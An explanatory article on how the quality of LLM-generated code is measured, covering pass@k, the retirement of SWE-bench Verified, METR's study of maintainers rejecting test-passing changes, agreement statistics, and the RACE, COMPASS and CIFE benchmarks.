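# Benchmarks and LLM judges for the quality of generated code

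## What is code quality, and what can be measured besides passing tests?

Code quality is how well a program serves the people who run it and the people who later have to change it. Good code gives correct results without wasting time or memory, resists attack, and is clear enough for another programmer to repair or extend. Code quality has become a more important subject since large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began to write a large share of new software. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Most coding benchmarks score only whether the program passes its tests. A smaller and newer group also scores some of the other qualities.

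### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result. A test for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the function returns 1, 2, 3. Tests became the usual way to grade code-writing models after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Before then, researchers mostly scored a model's program by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution, one known to be acceptable. The weakness of this method is that many different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues used it to score programs from their own model, Codex, right and wrong programs often got similar scores.

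A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so the standard measure is pass@k: the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k solutions and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the c solutions that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

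where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible batch of k solutions, and the top counts the batches that contain nothing but failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions and three pass. For k = 1, seven of the ten possible batches fail, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible batches contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83 here, is biased. Scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The first figure applies to a programmer who wants a single working answer.

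Any pass@k score also depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended HumanEval with many more tests for the same problems. Scores fell for almost every model, by up to 19.3% at k = 1 and 28.9% at k = 100, because much of the code that had counted as correct was wrong. Tests can produce both false positives, by accepting bad solutions, and false negatives, by rejecting good ones.

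### Pull requests and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs, usually through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase. It is reviewed by a maintainer, a developer who is responsible for the codebase and decides which changes to merge. On the hosting site GitHub, collaborators comment on the change line by line while automated checks such as tests run against it (GitHub, *About pull requests*). Because review is separate from the tests, a maintainer can reject a change that passes all of them.

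SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, builds each task from a resolved issue, typically a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change. Hidden tests grade the change, with no human review. It must pass the tests that failed on the old code without breaking those that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset soon became standard in announcements of new models.

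By 2026, SWE-bench Verified was no longer informative. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, lists a top score of 97.00% as of September 1, 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The next two models were less than a point behind, a difference of three or four tasks out of 500. Vals AI now labels the benchmark as archived.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting the score in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is flawed tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Because the audit covered only problems that had given o3 trouble, the rate is weak evidence about the other 362. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which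 the description never mentions, so a valid fix that uses another name fails at once. Another problem's description covers one bug, but its tests check for three.

The second reason is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench draws on public code that many AI developers use for training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix and details of the problem when given little more than a task's identifier. OpenAI found signs of contamination in every frontier model it tested.

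The audit judged about 82 problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The later top score of 97% leaves only 15 of the 500 problems unsolved, so the leading model must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Some of those passes may come from skill in guessing a project's conventions, and some from prior knowledge of the answers, but nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone.

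OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken. This time the faults included tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

### The dimensions of quality

Better tests would fix some of this, but they would still measure only one part of quality. The most widely used list of the parts is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard last revised in November 2023 (ISO, 2023). It divides software product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Several of these make sense only for a finished product in use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a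 review of 628 studies on improving LLM-generated code, keeps the four that researchers can usually measure in source code, and most benchmarks draw on the same four. Each is a quality dimension, meaning an aspect of code that receives its own score.

Correctness falls under functional suitability and means that the program gives accurate results. Efficiency covers running time and the use of resources such as memory. arc42's summary, *ISO/IEC 25010*, defines security as the degree to which a product protects information so that people and other systems have only the access proper to them. Maintainability is how easily the intended maintainers can modify the product. The two parts of maintainability in the standard that matter most here are analysability, which is how easily a person can work out what a change would affect and where a fault lies, and modifiability, which is how easily a person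 can make the change without breaking something. Readability is not one of the standard's nine characteristics, but Kadam groups it with maintainability, which is reasonable because a programmer has to understand code before changing it safely.

Researchers have not given the four equal attention. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, sorted more than a hundred papers by the ISO characteristics and found that the research focused mainly on security and efficiency. In two workshops run by the same team, industry practitioners instead put maintainability and readability first and worried that repair work on generated code would accumulate. The workshops were small (15 participants, three of whom co-wrote the study), but the mismatch is easy to believe, because no tool measures clarity as directly as a timer measures running time.

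### Two functions that pass the same tests

The following Python functions both find the values that occur more than once in a list. The first compares every item with every later item:

```python
def f(l):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(l)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(l)):
            if l[i] == l[j] and l[i] not in r:
                r.append(l[i])
    return sorted(r)
```

The second goes through the list once and keeps a set of the items it has met, a structure in which Python can look up a value almost instantly:

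```python
def find_duplicates(items):
    seen = set()
    duplicates = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            duplicates.add(item)
        seen.add(item)
    return sorted(duplicates)
```

Both functions return 4, 7 for the list 4, 7, 4, 9, 7. They return the same result for any ordinary list of numbers or words, so no correctness test can distinguish them, and a model would get the same pass@k whichever one it wrote.

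The second function is more efficient. On a list of 10,000 different items, it makes 10,000 lookups, while the first makes 49,995,000 comparisons. A test with a huge list and a strict time limit would catch the difference, but such a test measures efficiency. The second function is also easier to read. A reader can tell what it is for from the name `find_duplicates`, but has to trace two nested loops to work out what `f` does, and could easily mistake the letter `l` for the digit 1. The two are equally secure in most settings, but if the first sits behind a public web form, a stranger could keep the server busy by submitting a very long list.

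Correctness still has to come first. A function that always returned an empty list would be faster, shorter and simpler than either of these, but it would be useless. Kadam therefore treats correctness as a control, so a gain in another dimension does not count as an improvement if the program stops working.

Real generated code can also pass its tests and still be slow or insecure. In one result Kadam collects, GPT-4's solutions to a set of programming problems took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. In another benchmark, BaxBench, attacks succeeded against around half of the server programs that had passed all their functional tests.

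### Three kinds of instrument

Benchmarks score these dimensions in three ways. Automatic measurement includes timing a program, attacking it, or running a static analyser, a tool that reports measurements or rule violations without running the code. A human label is a rating or verdict from a developer who has read the code. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or approve code written by people or models. For the two functions above, a timer could measure efficiency, while a developer or an LLM judge could rate the naming. Many benchmarks combine these methods. Kadam considers every measure of the dimensions beyond correctness a proxy that researchers have found reasons to doubt, so a score needs checking against other evidence.

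### Agreement and validity

That check usually means giving the same code to two graders, often an LLM judge and a developer, and comparing the results. Three statistics are commonly used for this comparison.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The common version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 (the paired scores lie on a falling straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they lie on a rising straight line). A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, uses only the order of the scores. Neither requires the scores to match. If a developer gives three programs 3, 4 and 5 points and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same score. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists Pearson correlation among the methods that are often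 used to measure agreement but were not designed for it. Correlation suits a benchmark that only has to rank models, but it is a poor guide when a fixed score decides whether code is acceptable.

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who sort items into categories, such as "merge" and "reject". It corrects for luck, because even graders who toss coins will sometimes agree. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

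where pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 pull requests, and agree on 84: they both approve 82 and both reject 2. That sounds good. But two people who each approved 90% at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. Kadam's own review supplies a happier case. An LLM had screened thousands of papers for relevance, and an engineer who repeated 322 of the decisions without seeing them agreed on 91.4%, for a kappa of 0.78. Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is, and Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing its values between studies except in broad terms.

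Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, tolerates missing ratings, and can count small disagreements less than large ones. With squared differences on a five-point scale, for example, ratings of 4 and 5 add 1 to the disagreement, while ratings of 1 and 5 add 16. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.80 therefore means that the graders disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary thresholds: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

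Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Graders can agree perfectly on a score that has little validity. For example, any two people who count the lines of the functions above will get 7 for `f` and 8 for `find_duplicates`, but a benchmark that treated shorter code as more readable would wrongly prefer `f`. Discovering that mistake requires comparing the line counts with other evidence. For code, that evidence generally comes from developers: how they rate a program, how long they take to change it, or whether they would merge it.

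## How often would maintainers reject code that passes the tests?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had maintainers review code that passed the tests. It concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct.

METR had tried this on a small scale the year before. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a file editor) running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to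 fix each of those. Four changes, judged by people who do not maintain the projects, cannot establish a general rate, so the 2026 study used maintainers as reviewers and covered far more code.

### How the maintainers reviewed the code

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The code came from earlier benchmark runs of five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, and the main results cover the 265 that had passed the hidden tests.

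Maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Because several models had attempted the same issue, METR spread their versions over separate rounds. It found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

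METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable features. Knowing the author could well have affected their decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which 239 respondents said how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when the change was AI-generated, for all eight types of change in the survey. For refactoring, which restructures code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-generated version and 21 were more willing.

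### The correction for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another and apply their standards unevenly, so some refusals reveal little about the code. To estimate how many, METR slipped in 47 human-written reference solutions, changes that the projects really had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as the ceiling and divides every acceptance rate by it:

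corrected rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets a corrected rate of 50%. Test scores don't need this correction, because every reference solution passes the tests.

With this adjustment, METR does not penalize the models for strictness that the maintainers also applied to human code. Much of that strictness concerned finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the reference solutions about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

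The corrected rate may overstate or understate the share of good changes. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good code but never accept bad code. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the changes were good, and the corrected 50% would be too high. The correction could also be too small. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes from their project's history and accepted them for that reason, in which case the true rate at which they accept good code is below 68%. The correction also cannot identify which refusals were mistakes, and it does not change the ranking of the models.

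The ceiling is also imprecise. It is based on only 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### The size of the gap

Before the correction, the models' average test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.7 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23% before the correction and 33% after it. The corrected gap ranges from 16 points with a ceiling of 54% to 29 points with a ceiling of 80%.

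METR also split the results in several ways. In the table, a positive figure in the last column means test scores rose faster than acceptance rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | Difference in yearly improvement (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All projects, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All projects, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
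| scikit-learn, corrected | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, corrected | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, corrected | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether the differences come from the projects or the reviewers.

METR repeated the comparison with a lower threshold, counting any test-passing change that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so maintainers' objections to minor details do not explain the result.

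METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length, so both figures involve extrapolation.

Human code also has a higher merge rate in ordinary practice. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged 54.4% of agents' pull requests for improving performance, compared with 73.3% of people's. These rates are harder to interpret because reviewers could often see who had written the code, and some changes may have had no human reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review.

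### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. "Code quality" covered bad style, verbosity and disregard for the project's conventions. "Breaks other code" meant the change damaged something else in the project. "Core functionality" meant the change did not properly solve the reported problem.

The last two are false positives, meaning correctness failures that the hidden tests missed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to core functionality. The 24-point gap therefore reflects correctness as well as readability and maintainability, and more thorough tests would have closed part of it.

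Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its test-passing code. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show these differences, because a rejection for a badly named variable counts the same as one for an unfixed bug.

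### Limits of the study

Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the faults. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2025 finding that projects merge most pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that a person revises nearly half of the merged ones first. Maintainers in METR's study might also have accepted many of the submissions they refused after revisions.

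The review also differed from normal work. The old copies of the projects could not run continuous integration, the automated tests and style checks that a project applies to each proposed change, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them not to penalise a change for lacking tests of its own. If the 2025 pilot is a guide, this helped the models considerably, because all four changes that passed the tests there lacked adequate tests of their own. The issues were old, and all the code came from one agent set-up.

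METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as a refusal, which assumes that the tests never reject valid code. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and found valid code for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. But METR did not pick the 31 changes at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

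OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives some reason to suspect that maintainers would accept a higher share of failing changes. Of the 138 often-failed tasks it covered, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details and so rejected many working fixes. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failing changes, the corrected gap would shrink to about 12 points. If the ceiling for human code were also 54% instead of 68%, the gap would nearly vanish. That is unlikely, because both numbers would have to be at the far end of their ranges, and a working fix can still be too untidy to merge. A real gap is by far the most likely explanation, but the standard error of 2.7 understates the uncertainty about its size.

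### The dispute over whether merge rates were rising

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' scores by release date. Its figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance rates by about 18. The difference, 9.6 points a year, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It drops to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release, and it reverses for scikit-learn. METR therefore calls this weak evidence that acceptance rates improve more slowly than test scores.

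A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, argues that merge rates were not rising at all. It uses leave-one-out cross-validation to compare three descriptions of the rates: a rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant. This method fits each description to all the models but one, predicts the missing model's rate, and repeats this for every model. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line. From this, the post concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

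The re-analysis shows that there is little evidence for the upward slope, but it does not support the stronger conclusion. The square roots of the scores give typical errors of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, and with five models a difference that small could easily be luck. Only one of the five dates from 2024, so the lower part of the supposed step rests on a single model. The other four came out within about seven months of each other in 2025, from two companies and in different sizes, which makes them a poor sample for detecting a trend. Even a flat merge rate would not imply that the models had stopped improving. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 the rate hardly changed, but many failures went from broken code to working code in poor style.

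Joel Becker, a co-author of the METR study, drew almost the opposite lesson. He expects even a tenfold shortfall to close fast because AI capabilities double every three to six months, The Decoder reports. At that pace, the maintainers' time horizon for a new model would reach 50 minutes between 8 and 16 months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025. The forecast depends on success with maintainers growing as quickly as success on tests. METR's data can't confirm or rule that out, because the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times is more than 13 years wide.

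Merge rates for newer models would be better evidence, but the Entropic Thoughts post acknowledges having none for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter research updates through November 2026, contains no follow-up.

Benchmark developers have tried to build the maintainer's standard into the score. The AI coding company Cognition worked with maintainers of 36 projects on FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether code is fit to merge (Cognition, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench from Snorkel AI (2026), reports what it calls a "tasteful" solve rate. In July 2026, three models tied for first place on it with 34.7%. One of them was Claude Opus 5, the top scorer on SWE-bench Verified. Senior SWE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified use different tasks, so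 the gap between Claude Opus 5's scores on them doesn't measure how often maintainers would reject code that passes the tests.

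## How do benchmarks turn quality into automatic scores?

METR needed four maintainers to review 296 changes. That is too slow and expensive for a benchmark that compares dozens of models on thousands of programs, so many benchmark developers use software to score quality instead. They choose a property that software can measure, such as the length of a function, and treat it as evidence of a broader quality. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called RACE, whose prompts request code with particular properties. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of code that models wrote without being asked for such properties. The two designs can rank the same models differently, and both depend on formulas that predate language models.

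### Cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. Each `if` and each loop counts as a decision, because the program can go more than one way there. Of the two duplicate-finding functions shown earlier, `find_duplicates` has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3. `f` has two loops and one `if`, which gives 4, or 5 in tools that also count the `and` inside the condition. A higher number means more routes through the code for a reader to follow and a tester to check. Thomas McCabe, who proposed the measure in 1976, recommended a limit of 10.

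The Maintainability Index combines complexity with size:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC

Here G is the cyclomatic complexity, LOC is the number of lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. V is the Halstead volume, which measures the code's size. It equals N log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators (such as +) and operands (such as variable names), and n is the number of different ones. The line `total = price + tax` contains five operators and operands, all different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6.

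For a short function with V = 100, G = 3 and LOC = 10, the index is

171 − 23.9 − 0.7 − 37.3 ≈ 109

Many tools multiply the result by 100/171 to convert it to a scale from 0 to 100, which turns 109 into 64. Length matters far more than branching in this formula. Ten extra decisions would lower the original 109 by 2.3 points, while doubling the number of lines would lower it by 11.2 even if nothing else changed.

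RACE uses a variant that rewards comments by adding 50 sin(√(2.4C)) before rescaling, where C is the proportion of comment lines. The example function scores 64 if it has no comments. If a fifth of its lines are comments and the other values stay the same, it scores 82, whether or not the comments are useful. This calculation treats C as a fraction, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a percentage. Entering percentages would make the sine swing up and down, so 10% comments would subtract 49 points before rescaling and 20% would add 30.

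### RACE: quality as a list of requests

RACE covers readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. To build it, Zheng and colleagues took definitions of these dimensions from software-engineering research and chose measurable factors for each. They added each factor to the prompt as a requirement and wrote a program to check whether the model met it.

Readability, for example, partly depends on consistent names. One prompt therefore includes the instruction "use camel case for both function names and variable names", which means writing `findDuplicates` instead of `find_duplicates`. The checker converts the model's code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and compares the names with the required pattern. The solution counts as a success only if the names match and the code passes its tests.

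| Dimension | Factor | Source of the problems | Cases | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Test results | HumanEval+, MBPP+, ClassEval, LeetCode | 923 | Solve the problem |
| Readability | Names | HumanEval+ | 984 | Use camel case or snake case |
| Readability | Length | HumanEval+ | 492 | Keep lines and functions under set limits |
| Readability | Comments | HumanEval+ | 328 | Describe each function, or comment on each line |
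| Maintainability | Maintainability Index | ClassEval | 100 | Write code with good maintainability |
| Maintainability | Modularity | LeetCode | 540 | Use exactly one, two or three functions |
| Efficiency | Time and memory | LeetCode | 101 | Meet a stated time or memory complexity |

HumanEval+ is the extended HumanEval described earlier, and MBPP+ is a similar set of basic Python exercises. ClassEval problems require a whole class, which is a bundle of related functions and data. LeetCode is a website of competition problems. The same problem appears several times with different requirements. For example, pairing each of the 164 HumanEval+ problems with six naming instructions gives 984 cases.

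Efficiency gets a graded score. For each problem, Zheng and colleagues time a fast and a slow reference solution, with running times T₁ and T₂. A model's solution with running time T then receives

100 × (1 − (T − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁))

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 100. If the references take 2 and 10 seconds, a solution that takes 4 seconds scores 75. The corresponding formula for memory has a slip as printed: it would give full marks to the reference solution that uses more memory.

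Zheng and colleagues tested 28 models, which are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest overall score, 63.5 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next with 62.3. Some requirements made the models' code less correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.4% of HumanEval+ problems without extra requirements, but 50.0% when it had to keep lines under 60 characters and functions under 20 lines.

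In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues put two to five requirements in each LeetCode prompt, chosen from naming, length, comments, modularity and efficiency. They counted only solutions that were correct and met every requirement. With five requirements, almost all models scored close to zero.

Zheng and colleagues blame the drop on benchmarks that reward correctness alone, but much of it comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that meets each of five independent requirements 60% of the time will meet all five only 8% of the time. The prompts with five requirements also always included modularity, and only o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored above 45% when modularity was tested alone. The result shows that the models could not reliably satisfy a whole list of requirements, but it does not show that longer lists confused them.

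RACE was also meant to be harder to inflate through contamination, since a memorised answer is unlikely to fit a new requirement. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, StarCoderBase-7B, on the benchmark problems. After ten passes, it solved 97.6% of HumanEval+ and scored 43.8 overall on RACE, while a copy trained on other data solved 22.6% and scored 19.1. RACE therefore resists contamination better than tests alone, but contamination still more than doubled the model's score.

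### COMPASS: quality without a request

COMPASS consists of 50 problems from public contests that Codility, a company that runs programming tests, held between 2011 and 2021. Meaden and colleagues score three dimensions separately. Correctness is the percentage of ordinary tests that a solution passes. Efficiency is the percentage it passes in a separate set of tests with very large inputs and strict time limits based on expert solutions. For quality, they use CodeScene, a commercial static analyser that examines features including complexity, nesting, function length, duplication and naming, and convert its rating to a score out of 100.

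Three models each generated 64 Python solutions to each problem. Some prompts stressed correctness, speed or both, but none mentioned readability or maintainability. The table gives the mean scores.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |

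On both correctness and efficiency, o4-mini-high ranks first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Claude Opus 4 last. On quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first, Claude Opus 4 second and o4-mini-high last.

However, the quality ranking mostly reflects a few unusually messy sets of solutions and is a poor guide to how the models usually write code. On four of the 50 problems, o4-mini-high's average quality score was below 50. Without those four, its average would be about 93.0, ahead of Claude Opus 4's 92.6. The two models' medians across all the problems are also nearly the same, at 93.7 and 93.8.

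Scores could also be high even when the analyser found problems. CodeScene flagged about two thirds or more of each model's solutions for functions with several chunks of nested logic, yet the average quality scores were still around 90.

Meaden and colleagues compare the models with 393,150 human submissions from the original contests. The average human score was 23.3%. By their estimate, o4-mini-high did better than 97.8% of contestants on an average problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 96.3% and Claude Opus 4 better than 76.6%. These percentiles are rough because the calculation assumes that human scores follow a bell curve, but on many problems at least half the submissions scored zero. The human data contain no quality scores, so the comparison covers only correctness and efficiency and cannot show whether a quality score of 93 is good or bad for a contestant.

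### Requested quality and default quality

RACE mostly measures requested quality, meaning how well a model follows instructions about its code, while COMPASS measures default quality, meaning the quality of the code a user gets after describing only the problem. A model can do well on requested quality and badly on default quality, or the reverse.

A request makes the standard explicit, which suits projects with their own conventions. It can also make checking easier, because a program can verify a limit of 60 characters per line but not an instruction to write clearly. But the score may reflect how well the model follows instructions more than the quality of its code. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini followed requests for snake case in 98.8% of cases and for camel case in 42.7%. Python programmers normally use snake case, so the model was worst at following an instruction that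 most of them would consider odd. The function `f` would also satisfy a simple snake-case rule, because its one-letter names are all lower case.

Default quality is closer to what a casual user experiences, but the model isn't told what standard its code will be scored against. A contest solution is usually a single short program that nobody will maintain, so splitting it into many small functions may help little. A low score could mean that the model writes poor code, or that it left out extra structure because the task didn't seem to need it.

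Asking a model for better code does not always improve what it writes by default. Kadam tested techniques for improving code quality on four models. With a single attempt, instructions to write better code increased the number of maintainability issues that a static analyser reported in every model's code. Complexity and the scores from LLM judges barely changed. A benchmark that only measures whether models follow specific rules could miss this, because each rule specifies exactly what the model should do.

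Later benchmarks have extended the requested-quality design to more kinds of instruction. *SWE-IF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced 30 coding instructions, each with a fixed program that checks compliance. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-IF adds these kinds of instructions to problems from two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The instructions cover documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and the structure of the logic. In tests of 31 models, a combination of correctness and instruction-following matched human preferences best, which suggests that users care about more than whether the code works.

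*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) allows a wider range of instructions by replacing the checking programs with an LLM judge. It has 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each, such as setting a random seed, adding a comment to each function or meeting a stated time complexity. Some constraints, such as leaving out combinations that contain the number 7, concern what the program should do rather than how well it is written.

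CIFE gives three scores. The soft score is the average share of constraints that a solution satisfies, the strict score is the share of solutions that satisfy all of them, and the joint score is the share that satisfy all of them and are also correct. GPT-4o scored 92.4%, 65.6% and 47.9% respectively. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 96.7%, 84.0% and 72.0%. As in RACE, much of the drop from soft to strict comes from requiring a solution to meet every constraint at once. A model that met each of seven independent constraints 92.4% of the time would meet all seven only 58% of the time. GPT-4o's strict score is higher than that, which suggests that its failures clustered in the same solutions.

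CIFE has wider coverage but weaker evidence. Gunnu and colleagues did not run tests. They used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate many of the constraints, judge whether solutions met them and judge whether the code was correct. Two professional developers checked a sample of the constraint judgements and agreed closely with the model (a kappa of 0.83). The study reports no such check for the correctness judgements, on which the joint score also depends.

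Two benchmarks apply the idea to coding agents. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) spreads its requirements over several turns of a conversation. They include limits on lines of code, comment length and over-engineering. *Harness-IF* (2026) places its rules in different locations, such as the user's messages, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a file in the project. It marks each rule as passed, failed or not applicable, so an agent that never creates a branch doesn't get credit for obeying a rule about branch names.

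### One composite score or several

A single score makes models easy to rank, but someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. Meaden and colleagues weight correctness, efficiency and quality equally, yet quality has almost no influence on the result because the models' quality scores all lie within four points of one another. The composite gap between o4-mini-high and Claude Opus 4 is about 26 points. Efficiency, where the scores differ by 58 points, adds 19 points to the gap, correctness adds 8, and quality subtracts 1.

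An average also lets a high score in one dimension make up for failure in another. On a COMPASS problem called `cartesian_sequence`, Claude Opus 4's solutions passed an average of 4.2% of the correctness tests and 0.3% of the efficiency tests, so they would have been almost useless to a user. Their quality score of 90.7 still brings the average of the three dimensions to about 32.

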